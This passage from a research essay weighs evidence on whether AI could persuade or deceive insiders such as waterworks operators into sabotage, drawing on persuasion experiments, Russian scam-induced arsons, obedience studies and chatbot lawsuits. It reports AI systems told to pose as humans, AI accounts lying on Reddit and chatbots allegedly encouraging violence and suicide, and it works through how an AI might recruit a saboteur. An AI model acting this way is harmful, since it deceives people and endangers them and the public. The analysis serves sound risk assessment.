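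The fading of a persuasive effect is less of an obstacle to a persuader that stays in touch, because it can talk to the person again the next day and make its serious request when they are most willing. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations with an AI add up or only keep the effect from fading. For cultivation, that question matters more than how long the effect of one conversation lasts.

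### Manipulation in politics, finance and health

Honest argument may be the wrong thing to test, since someone recruiting a saboteur would have no reason to be honest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports nine experiments on manipulation using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements. About a third of them then read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to an AI with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them. The rest talked to an AI instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

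Afterwards, participants had what they believed was a chance to commit real money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a bonus worth about $3 to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake a smaller bonus on their chosen investments, and in health, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The table compares the cards with the AI instructed to manipulate. The "changed sides" columns include only people who initially disagreed with what the cards or the AI promoted.

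| Domain | Changed sides: cards | Changed sides: AI | Committed money: cards | Committed money: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

In all three domains the manipulative AI changed more minds than the six information cards did, but its effect on what people did with their money was much smaller. In policy and health, where people had to give money away to a cause, the differences in money could be due to chance. The difference in finance is more reliable, but people who staked their bonus hoped to make a profit, so it wasn't a sacrifice. The cards were themselves persuasive, so the table understates what the AI would achieve compared with no persuasion.

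Manipulative techniques added little. In the policy experiments, the AI instructed to manipulate used such techniques in 30.3% of its replies and the other AI in 8.8%, but their results were statistically indistinguishable. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt. The appeals may not have caused this, because the AI may have used them more when it was already failing to persuade. No technique had a detectable link with what people did.

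Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These differences, along with the large ones between finance and health, make it hard to generalize about how manipulable people are. Waterworks operators might be harder to manipulate than any of these groups because they know their equipment well, or easier if they are used to following instructions from a screen.

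### A week with a simulated fraudster

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. Gressel and colleagues came closer to cultivation in their simulated romance scam, although they kept the relationships platonic. Each of 22 participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. Both partners seemed to be people, but one was an AI instructed to deny it. The AI made typing mistakes, waited before replying and started conversations.

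Participants trusted the AI more than the human and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. In this small group, 46% of participants (10 people) installed it when the AI asked, and 18% (4 people) did when the human asked.

If the two partners were equally persuasive, a gap at least this large would arise by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps. The figure would fall below the 5% threshold researchers usually use only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI's true success rate among people like these could plausibly be between about a quarter and two-thirds.

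The comparison has other problems besides chance. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, and they gave different explanations, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who fitted the chats into their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real fraudsters have months of practice, and that many work under threat, which gives them far more desperate reasons to succeed.

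The safest conclusion is that an AI can maintain a false identity for a week and win trust about as well as lightly trained people can, and probably better. The higher trust scores support this more firmly than the installations do. The experiment also shows part of the gap between trust and sabotage, since 12 of the 22 participants didn't install even a free app for the AI after a week of friendly daily conversation.

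### Why the gains have not appeared outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked in politics and on social media for the effects one might expect if AI can out-persuade world champions, and found almost none. His main example is the 2026 US midterm elections. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle and that about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The total grew quickly towards the end, from at least $80 million in early September, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Republicans nevertheless lost badly, and Tadepalli notes that polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

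This is weak evidence about persuasive conversation because voters can't argue with an ad, even one made with AI. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows whether Republicans would have done even worse without the ads.

Campaign text messages are a better test. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) described bots that are trained to sound like candidates and can talk to thousands of voters at once. People in the industry disagreed about whether the bots would transform campaigning or just annoy people. Tadepalli, drawing on CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, writes that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Campaigns used such bots mainly to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so the low response is better evidence of how much attention voters gave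 the bots than of how persuasive the bots were.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks attention is the main bottleneck. Researchers pay participants to read what a chatbot writes, but a campaign has to interrupt people who are doing something else. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving.

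Linch judges that, overall, current AI is somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This is well below what the experiments suggest, partly because Linch counts attracting attention and building relationships as persuasion, and partly because Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to results from artificial settings.

Linch also describes a case in which AI did better in the field than in a test. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more successful than about 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that the same model wrote for similar discussions, the model scored only around the 78th percentile. The AI also lied freely in the secret experiment, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor.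 The two figures measure different things, but the case fits Simon's explanation, because people on that forum have already chosen to listen.

An attacker who approaches strangers must first get them to engage, just as a campaign must. This is not an obstacle when the target has been chatting with an online friend for three months or is an operator who consults an AI assistant every day. The failure of AI persuasion in the midterms is therefore a reason to expect most approaches to strangers to fail, but it is much less reassuring about people who are already talking to an AI.

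### From small acts to grave ones

In the experiments, AI's influence usually weakened as the act became more demanding. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, the manipulative AI beat the cards by 18 points at getting opponents to change sides, by 7 at getting people to say they would sign a petition, and by about 3 at getting them to donate. The groups partly differed, so the comparison is rough. None of the acts cost more than a few pounds, and sabotage is so much more serious that the trend can't simply be extended to it.

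The answer also depends on how one applies the experimental effect to sabotage. Suppose 1 in 10,000 employees would commit sabotage after reading information cards, and an AI has the same effect on sabotage as it had in one of these experiments. The table shows how many would then commit sabotage, using either the donation result for public policy or the much larger effect on which investment fund people preferred. The 1 in 10,000 rate is invented, and the donation effect may be due to chance.

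| How the AI's effect carries over | Saboteurs per 10,000, from the donation result | Saboteurs per 10,000, from the fund result |
|---|---|---|
| It adds the same number of percentage points | 261 | About 3,000 |
| It multiplies the odds by the same factor | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| It makes everyone more willing by the same amount | 1.6 | 16 |

The first row is absurd because it would mean that one conversation could turn hundreds or thousands of ordinary employees into saboteurs. People assume roughly this when they hear that AI raised petition signing by 19.7 points and imagine a similar rise in a terrible act.

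The last row assumes that willingness follows a bell curve, with the few people who would commit sabotage at one extreme. If everyone becomes slightly more willing, the number who would commit a rare act grows by a larger factor than the number who would commit a common one. This is the best argument that modest effects on ordinary choices could be dangerous. But people probably don't all move by the same amount. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who weren't already sympathetic changed their behaviour least, and almost every employee is unsympathetic to sabotage.

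Deciding whether to commit sabotage may be a different kind of decision from deciding how much to donate. Someone giving to charity weighs one good thing against another. An operator deciding whether to disable a cooling system has to overcome a rule against hurting people, and may not treat it as something to weigh. If so, an AI that could persuade every participant to donate the whole bonus might still have no effect on the operator. Deception avoids this obstacle, because an operator who thinks she is running a routine test doesn't believe she is hurting anyone. The experiments with small favours are therefore much more informative about her case.

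### From small averages to rare individuals

The small average effects also don't show that AI has no dangerous effect on anyone. The experiments are too small to catch very rare responses, and they limit how strongly anyone can respond. A participant who would have given Save the Children £10,000 could give no more than £1, and so looks the same as someone who would have given only £1. Similarly, someone ready to break the law for nuclear disarmament could sign the petition only once.

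The field evidence has a similar limitation. Tadepalli looks for election swings and for influence campaigns that reach large audiences, which is the right way to look for mass persuasion. But if a chatbot had persuaded ten voters to do something drastic, it would not have changed how accurate the polls were.

Low response rates are also less of a problem for someone who needs only one person. At the rates Tadepalli gives, texting a million people would bring 17,000 replies, and between 1,700 and 3,400 people would stay engaged for an hour or more. In the hypothetical search where an AI found one saboteur on average, only 1,000 people in a million came to trust it. Texting about an election for an hour is far from trusting the sender, but these rates suggest that the early steps of such a search are feasible.

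At the same rates, an attacker targeting one waterworks with 40 operators would get a reply from fewer than one of them on average. The chance that any of them stayed for an hour would be at most about one in seven.

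## Cases in which remote contact ended in sabotage or an attempt

Since 2022, telephone fraudsters in Russia have persuaded some of their victims to set fire to buildings, which researchers can't ask people to do. A scam-induced attack is an arson or bombing that a fraud victim carries out on the fraudster's instructions. The fullest investigation is *The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer* (2025) by Mediazona, an independent Russian news outlet, which used court rulings and press reports to count 187 attacks by January 2025.

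### Arson on a caller's orders

Early in the war in Ukraine, most people who attacked Russian military enlistment offices were protesting. By 2024, almost all attackers whose motives Mediazona could establish were fraud victims.

| Year | Scam-induced attacks | Attacks in protest against the war |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from the invasion) | 6 | 71 |
| 2023 | 89 | 21 |
| 2024 | 92 | 1 |

The attacks came in waves, with at least 37 in six days around the start of August 2023 and 65 between 13 and 27 December 2024. The waves presumably reflect how many people the callers asked, because Russians' willingness to commit arson can't have risen sharply for two weeks and then fallen back. What the callers asked for may also have mattered, since dozens of the December attackers only set off fireworks. Mediazona also counted at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the three-day presidential election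 of March 2024, when people poured dye into ballot boxes or set fire to voting booths.

Most of these attacks did little damage. The targets included banks, police cars, post offices and a New Year's tree, and Small Wars Journal found no substantial evidence of strategic damage.

Many, but not all, of the attackers were pensioners. Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions* reports that over two days, police in St Petersburg and the surrounding region detained two elderly women, two men aged 18 and 20, and a 17-year-old girl. The cases in Mediazona's investigation include a cleaner, a clerk, a sailor and a bulldozer driver. None of the people Mediazona describes attacked their own workplace, so the Russian cases are only indirect evidence about insiders.

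### What the attackers believed

Mediazona read 45 verdicts, 24 of which retell the defendant's testimony in detail. The callers posed as bank staff, police or officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. They said criminals were after the victim's savings, sent forged documents as proof, and offered to help, which put the caller and the victim on the same side. The victim moved the money to a supposedly safe account, often took out loans as well, and lost all the money.

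Most victims stopped talking to the callers at that point. The callers told the rest that the thieves were hiding in a particular building and that a fire there would help the security services catch them and return the money.

These callers often needed only days or weeks to build trust, while romance fraudsters usually take months. They were faster because they claimed the authority of an institution that the victim already trusted or feared. They also made up for the shorter time by calling often. An 82-year-old woman in Perm spoke to them 155 times in nine days. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years* describes a 76-year-old woman who received hundreds of calls in a month before she set fire to a van. Making that many calls to cause one small fire takes a lot of labour, which an AI could supply far more cheaply.

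Lost savings gave most victims a reason to keep going, since stopping meant accepting that the money was gone. A woman in Tver had no savings and couldn't get a loan, so the callers took nothing from her, but she still set a fire to clear debts that didn't exist.

The callers also isolated their victims by forbidding them to discuss the operation, sometimes under a supposed secrecy agreement, and by staying in contact until the attack began. It didn't always help when someone else found out. The cleaner's son stood in her way and told her that the callers were fraudsters, but she pushed past him. The clerk's boss told her the same thing, but she replied that they really were from the FSB.

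The clerk's case is the most worrying for an employer, because colleagues are supposed to be one of the main obstacles to insider sabotage. Her boss recognised the fraud and still couldn't talk her out of it. However, a manager at a waterworks could take away an operator's access until someone had checked the story, without having to change her mind.

Accounts differ on why people believed the callers. Small Wars Journal emphasises trust, citing a September 2024 survey in which 63% of Russians said the security agencies deserved trust. Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, Russian investigative journalists writing for the think tank CEPA, emphasise fear. They argue that decades of living under the security services have left people feeling too powerless to question an order, however foolish it sounds.

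If trust is the main cause, the method could work in any workplace where staff trust the institution the caller claims to represent. If fear is the main cause, the method should work less well in countries where people can safely hang up on the police. The testimony doesn't show which it is. Mediazona notes that none of the convicted arsonists had a clear anti-war position and that character references often called them patriots, but a defendant in a Russian court has a strong reason to obtain such a reference.

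### Deception, with some coercion

The invented technician who wrecked a pump believed something false about his plant, but he knew he was committing sabotage. Most of the Russian arsonists knew they were lighting a fire but thought it was part of a police operation. They were led to act mainly by deception, because they misunderstood what kind of act it was. A pensioner who was sentenced to 10 years said, "I wanted the scammers to be jailed."

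The routes mix in practice, as five of Mediazona's cases show.

| Attacker | What the contact claimed, offered or threatened | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 77, Kaluga | A fire would help catch people who were going to fight for Ukraine | Deception |
| Woman of 66, St Petersburg | A fire would lure out the scammers, and she would get a reward for starting it or a large debt for refusing | Deception, with payment and a threat |
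| Woman of 48, Altai | Burning ballots would be the signal to arrest a fraudster, and refusing would make her an accomplice | Deception, then coercion |
| Man in the Sverdlovsk region | Soldiers were planning a terrorist attack, and his family would suffer if he didn't help | Failed deception, then coercion |
| Woman of 32, Volgograd region | She would earn 30,000 roubles (about $300) for pouring dye into a ballot box | Payment |

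Russian judges mostly treat the attackers as deliberate criminals. In 26 of the 45 verdicts, the judge accepted that somebody had deceived the defendant. In 23, the judge found that the defendant and the caller had acted together, and in 11 the judge concluded both. Defendants have a motive to exaggerate how thoroughly the callers fooled them, but the stolen savings and call records make it unlikely that many invented the whole story.

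A caller would need a different lie to get an operator to disable a cooling system, because the operator knows what happens when the cooling stops, while a pensioner can't easily tell whether a fire will help the police. But operators regularly follow instructions from inspectors and head-office staff they have never met, so an unfamiliar official might seem less strange to them than to a pensioner.

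### The people who refused

Nobody knows how many people the callers asked. If they asked 650 people to get the 65 attacks of December 2024, one in ten agreed. If they asked 650,000, it was one in 10,000. At a waterworks with 40 operators, the first rate would make at least one saboteur almost certain, and the second would give a chance of about 0.4%. (Operators may of course respond quite differently from people who have just lost their savings.)

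The closest figure for the number of people approached is an estimate from the security company Kaspersky Lab, cited by CEPA, that phone scammers contacted half of all Russians in 2025, or roughly 70 million people. If they contacted as many in the years that Mediazona covered, there was about one attack for every 370,000 people contacted. This rate greatly understates how often people agreed when asked to carry out an attack, because most of those contacted hung up, or lost their money without hearing anything about arson.

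The callers also filtered their victims, as romance fraudsters do, so even a high rate of agreement would be weak evidence of how likely a randomly chosen employee is to agree.

Refusals rarely leave a record, because someone can hang up and tell nobody. Mediazona mentions only a few, and one became known after Petr Vetchinkin, an 18-year-old student in Moscow, died by suicide shortly before New Year. His mother said that strangers had been calling him that day and that he had refused to carry out an attack. The man from the Sverdlovsk region also refused at first, and his refusal is on record only because he gave in after the threats and a court convicted him.

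The number of attacks is uncertain too. The Moscow Times' *Russian Police Arrest 44 Amid Wave of Arson Attacks* (2024) gives an official figure of 55 crimes in nine days that December, which roughly fits Mediazona's 65 in two weeks. Soldatov and Borogan write of thousands of arrests, but their figure includes arrests for acts such as splashing paint on government buildings. Even with a better count of attacks, we could not calculate the share of requests that led to one without knowing how many requests were made.

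### From fires to bombs

Small Wars Journal reports that the callers moved on to bombings in 2025. The evidence for this is weaker than for the arsons, and much of it comes from the Russian state.

In August 2025 the FSB said that callers had persuaded five elderly women to prepare attacks on soldiers, and that the disguised explosives would have killed the women as well. Meduza's *Russia says Ukrainian intelligence scammed elderly women* (2025) attributes the whole account to the FSB, which did not say whether the women were in custody. The details resemble the earlier fraud cases, but the FSB has an interest in portraying Ukraine as willing to sacrifice elderly women in attacks.

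CEPA describes a similar case from that December. Police in the southern town of Volgodonsk stopped a 16-year-old girl near the City Hall with a bomb in her rucksack. Callers posing as the FSB had threatened her with prison and told her that the rucksack held money for a corrupt official. She thought she was helping the state to catch him. The callers used threats to make her cooperate, but they deceived her about the attack, and she did not know that she was carrying a bomb.

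A bombing in Moscow on 24 December 2025 killed two police officers and another man, and a second on 24 February 2026 killed an officer and the man carrying the bomb. Small Wars Journal links both to phone scammers, but the news reports don't confirm this. Investigators gave no motive for the February attack, according to the Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026), and The Moscow Times' *Explosion in Moscow Kills Police Officer After Attacker Detonates Bomb* (2026) gives a similar account from the Interior Ministry. Investigators later described the bomber as a 22-year-old man, according to Wolf's *Moscow rocked by apparent suicide bombing* (2026).

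The Russian state agency TASS mentioned both attacks alongside an official's warning about side jobs that seem well paid and harmless, which suggests that someone may have hired the men. A headline in Counter-IED Report's *Russia* says that someone detonated the bombs remotely. If so, the men may not have known they were about to die, whether they were acting for money or for a supposed FSB officer. Accounts of the December attack also differ on whether the man was in a car. Until investigators publish more, neither bombing can count as proof that a phone call can produce a suicide attack.

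Small Wars Journal also describes a murder on 13 March in which callers manipulated two people separately. They coerced a 20-year-old footballer into robbing and killing a woman, and persuaded her 16-year-old daughter to let him in by saying he was a law-enforcement officer. If the account is right, it is a worrying example for workplaces with a two-person rule, because the daughter only had to believe that he was there on official business.

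### Who directs the callers

The FSB says that most of the callers work from Ukraine. The Moscow Times' *Wave of Attempted Arson Attacks Hits Russia* (2024) reports that Kyiv did not respond to accusations that the December 2024 attacks came from its territory. Ukraine had large fraudulent call centres before the war. Mediazona cites researchers who found that these businesses had begun using patriotic slogans to recruit staff, but that the stolen money went into offshore accounts or cryptocurrency. A senior manager at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, claims instead that about 40% of it goes to the Ukrainian armed forces.

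Small Wars Journal considers it very likely that Ukrainian agents carry out or assist the attacks, though it says nobody can confidently attribute any single attack to them. It argues that 155 conversations with one pensioner are too much work for a prank. This is reasonable, since a scam business gains nothing from spending days on someone whose savings it has already taken. But callers could also be acting without orders, out of patriotism or for fun. A woman who set off fireworks in a bank and a supermarket recalled hearing the caller laugh.

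Whoever directs the callers, fraud had already paid for most of their search for compliant people. The callers asked victims to start fires only after the victims had proved compliant and lost money to them. A fraud business run by AI could offer access to its victims in the same way, even if it had no interest in sabotage itself.

### Obedience and the telephone

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on why people obey harmful orders at Yale University in the early 1960s. Participants thought they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told them to give another volunteer a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. The other volunteer was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first version that Milgram published, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest switch, marked 450 volts.

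When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants went that far. Some told him they were raising the voltage while giving weaker shocks. The Russian callers often dealt with this problem by asking the victim to keep the phone's camera on during the attack.

Other variations are closer to workplace conditions. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, none of the 20 participants reached the highest switch. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, only four of 40 participants continued to the end. An insider normally has a real boss and colleagues, so a remote contact who has to compete with them should do much worse than one whose victim is at home alone.

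Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archives, found that the experimenter often went well beyond the script in pressing people to continue, and that many participants suspected the shocks weren't real. In a 2020 analysis, Perry and colleagues found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. This suggests that Milgram's obedience figures overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone.

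The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants thought they were contributing to worthwhile science, rather than obeying blindly. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, nobody continued after the experimenter resorted to telling them they had no choice. Haslam and Reicher's explanation fits most of the Russian testimony, in which callers presented arson as a way to help other victims, but it fits the cases of outright threats less well.

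An experiment with nurses is more relevant to trained insiders. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues reported that a stranger calling himself a doctor had telephoned 22 nurses on hospital wards and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade nurses to accept such orders by telephone, but 21 of the 22 were on their way to give the drug when an observer stopped them.

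But in 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug that nurses knew well, and let them consult colleagues as they normally would. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Together, the two results are probably the best evidence for how to protect an insider from a false instruction. Professional training alone did little, but knowing what the drug would do and being able to ask colleagues apparently made a large difference.

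The same weakness has appeared outside experiments. For about a decade, until 2004, a caller or callers posing as police officers persuaded managers at dozens of American restaurants and shops to strip-search employees. The managers were insiders because they used authority their employer had given them, and they thought they were helping an investigation. At a McDonald's in Kentucky, the abuse went on for hours. It ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part, which led the assistant manager to phone her boss and discover the deception.

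### Paid recruits in Europe and Ukraine

Recruiters working for Russia have offered strangers money over messaging apps to commit sabotage. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicestershire, contacted the Russian mercenary group Wagner on Telegram. He then organised a group of men for a March 2024 arson attack on a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. A court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. Lithuanian prosecutors said that two young Ukrainians agreed to attack shops for €10,000 and a BMW, and that one of them started a fire at an IKEA store in Vilnius in May 2024.

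According to Small Wars Journal, the Russian campaign in Ukraine relies mainly on money. The first public reports of attempts to get civilians to plant bombs came from Ukraine, and similar reports from Russia followed. Ukraine's security service said in 2025 that roughly a quarter of the people it had detained over such attacks were minors. In March 2025, a bomb exploded while two teenagers were carrying it through Ivano-Frankivsk, killing one and badly injuring the other. Ukrainian officials said Russian handlers had promised the boys money and then detonated the bomb remotely.

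In these cases, the recruit needs to trust only that the payment will arrive, and doesn't have to love the recruiter or think that the fire serves a good cause. Payment is therefore a separate route from conversion, coercion and deception, though it can combine with any of them. In Ivano-Frankivsk it seems to have been combined with deception, since the teenagers had apparently agreed to plant a bomb for money but not to be blown up by it.

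It can be hard to tell whether attackers were recruited for pay or defrauded. The Moscow Times, citing TASS, reports that scammers had offered to pay many of the elderly people arrested in December 2024 for the attacks. Mediazona, however, found that most victims hoped to recover their own money. In five of Mediazona's 45 verdicts, the judge found a mercenary motive, usually the wish to recover stolen savings. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors in terrorism and sabotage cases* (2026) reports that the most common charges against the minors involved setting fire to railway relay cabinets, and that the youngest was 11. The total of 240 may include paid recruits, fraud victims and opponents of the war.

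These attacks fit the view that recruiters can make up for a lack of skill by contacting many people when almost anyone could do the job, but teenagers and petty criminals don't have access to a control room. A waterworks operator has a salary and a career to lose, so would probably want much more money. An offer of money for sabotage also reveals its purpose immediately, so an operator who refuses has something clear to report. The European cases don't show how many operators would accept if the price were high enough.

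### The Gavalas lawsuit

People were behind the requests in the Russian and European cases. In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had drawn his son Jonathan into delusions, sent him on armed missions and encouraged his suicide. O'Brien (2026) reported on the lawsuit for the Associated Press in *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*.

According to the fuller account of the complaint in the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36 and going through a divorce, began using Gemini in August 2025 for things like shopping and video games. He switched to a voice version that remembered earlier conversations, and within weeks the chatbot was calling him its husband. It allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service.

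According to the complaint, Gemini sent him in late September to a storage centre near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that was to become its body. Gemini encouraged him to cause a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the evidence and any witnesses. He went there armed with knives, but no truck came. He returned on 1 October, failed to get into a storage unit, and went home. He died by suicide the next day.

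Google disputes this account. Its *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that the company designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI, and that it referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A Google representative told the Miami Herald that the conversation was fantasy role-playing. According to the lawsuit, Gavalas asked Gemini whether the conversation was role-play, and Gemini said no.

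The complaint quotes selected messages without their full context. The chat logs run to about 2,000 printed pages, according to To Vima's *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report based partly on transcripts. Even if the quotations are accurate, they could mislead readers about how often Gemini encouraged him and how often it tried to stop him.

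No ruling on the substance of the case has been reported. In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss it. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the claims are about what the chatbot said rather than how Google designed it, and that treating words as a defective product raises free-speech problems. Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) gives a similar account. A court deciding such a motion generally assumes the alleged facts are true, so a ruling on it wouldn't establish what happened.

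If the allegations are accurate, this case is closer to conversion than any of the Russian arsons. Gavalas believed false things about the robot and the people following him, but he would have understood that he was going to cause a violent crash, and he would have done it for the chatbot's sake. The process took about seven weeks, and his family's lawyer says he had no history of mental illness. But he didn't attack anyone, and it isn't clear what he would have done if a truck and driver had actually arrived.

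The case is weaker evidence about insiders. Gavalas's father said his son suddenly left his job in late September, around when the missions allegedly began. An operator who did the same would lose access to the plant. Someone who thought federal agents were following him might also behave strangely enough for colleagues to notice. No one alleges that Gemini chose Gavalas to achieve a goal of its own. A system trying to recruit a saboteur would need him to stay calm and keep his job, which may be harder than drawing him into a shared fantasy.

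AI companies know roughly how many people use their chatbots, but the public doesn't know how often a chatbot has proposed something violent to a user who then ignored it. According to the lawsuit, Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it. Similar records for all users could show how many people receive violent suggestions and don't act on them.

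### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, who was carrying a loaded crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He told an officer he was there to kill the Queen, and he later admitted to an offence under the Treason Act. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of Indians.

In the weeks before, Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion chatbot he had created in the app Replika. He told it he was an assassin, and it said it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered that this was "very wise". Unlike the quotations in the Gavalas complaint, these messages were evidence in a criminal case that ended in a conviction. In 2023 a judge sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

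Chail had the idea for the attack before he met the chatbot. He had already applied for jobs with the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards in the hope of getting close to the royal family, and the judge found that his homicidal thoughts came before his psychosis. He wanted to commit the attack and knew what it was, but his case counts as conversion only in the loose sense that the chatbot encouraged a wish he already had.

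Nobody can tell whether he would have gone to Windsor without the encouragement. Someone planning an attack alone may lose confidence, and a friend would probably have argued with him or called the police. He had the chatbot in place of that friend, and its replies were approving. A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University similarly alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

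The insider equivalent of Chail would be a trained operator with a serious grievance who already imagines damaging the plant. An agreeable chatbot would only have to fail to object when he described the plan. An operator who developed this kind of wish after years in the job would already have the access that Chail sought through job applications, which failed. Without it, Chail ended up outside with a crossbow, facing armed police.

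## How willingness to commit extreme acts could be tested

Cases like Chail's become known because somebody acted, so they don't show how many people would refuse. To learn that, researchers would have to ask many insiders to commit sabotage and count how many agreed and how many refused. The ideal experiment would randomly assign the staff of many sites to months of contact with an AI, a skilled human or nobody. Each persuader would then ask the staff to cause real damage, and the researchers would compare how many people in each group did so.

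Researchers can't ethically test whether AI can persuade people to commit sabotage, because every success would be an act of sabotage. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in human experiments is indefensible, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of research ethics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety research group FAR.AI, also rules out testing on people whether AI can talk them into things like terrorism.

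Faking the damage solves only part of the problem. Suppose a contact persuades an operator to flip a switch that researchers have secretly disconnected. The plant is safe, but the operator now knows she was willing to endanger a town. If the contact spent months convincing her that the plant poisons people, a debriefing may not undo that belief. And if she agreed to the study beforehand, she may guess that the switch is a dummy, much as Orne and Evans's participants trusted that the acid would hurt nobody.

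King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically when more is at stake, for example in conversations about deeply held beliefs. Such conversations are still much less extreme than sabotage, so researchers need substitutes for testing sabotage directly.

### Requests of rising cost

Instead of extreme acts, researchers could ask participants to perform harmless acts that require increasing personal sacrifice. Participants would first say which acts they would refuse, such as giving up a day's pay or publicly supporting a cause they dislike. An AI or a trained human would then try to change their minds. If the AI's advantage over the human shrank as the sacrifice grew, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

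Existing experiments cover only low-stakes acts. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, people could donate part of a small bonus, and only to a group that shared the opinion they had just given. This tested whether people would act on their opinion, not whether they would act against their judgement. The groups were also invented, and participants had to stay in the browser window so that they couldn't look the groups up. An operator who gets a strange request can check it, so a realistic test should let participants check too.

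Even a good series of requests would stop well short of sabotage. If 40% of people agreed to the first request and each step up halved that share, 1 in 2,560 would agree after ten steps. But nobody knows how many steps away sabotage is, or whether people stop making this kind of trade-off once other people could get hurt. Researchers could get a little closer by asking participants to take money from another participant, who had agreed to the risk.

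### How many refusals are enough

If none of *n* randomly chosen people complies, the 95% upper limit on the true compliance rate is about 3/*n*. If a share *p* of people would comply, the chance that all *n* refuse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat *p* as ruled out when this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

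If all 3,000 people in a test refuse, the result rules out only agreement rates above 1 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 refusals with no agreements. A single agreement among 3,000 people would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 630.

Few studies are large enough to test this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 participants. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a persuader asked everyone in this and earlier studies to do something extreme, and they all refused.

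| Study | Participants | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated romance scam | 22 | 1 in 8 |
| MITRE's year of test messages | 72 | 1 in 24 |
| Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro | 610 | 1 in 200 |
| Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation experiments | 10,101 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Petition experiments | 14,779 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Experiments on political opinions | Nearly 77,000 | 1 in 26,000 |

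These limits are too generous because many participants were in comparison groups. In Google DeepMind's test, only 421 of the 610 people talked to an AI.

The more people an attacker can reach, the lower the rate of sabotage researchers need to rule out. Among the 40,000 operators at 1,000 hypothetical waterworks, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean an expected four saboteurs. To show that the expected number was below one, researchers would need 120,000 refusals, three times the number of operators.

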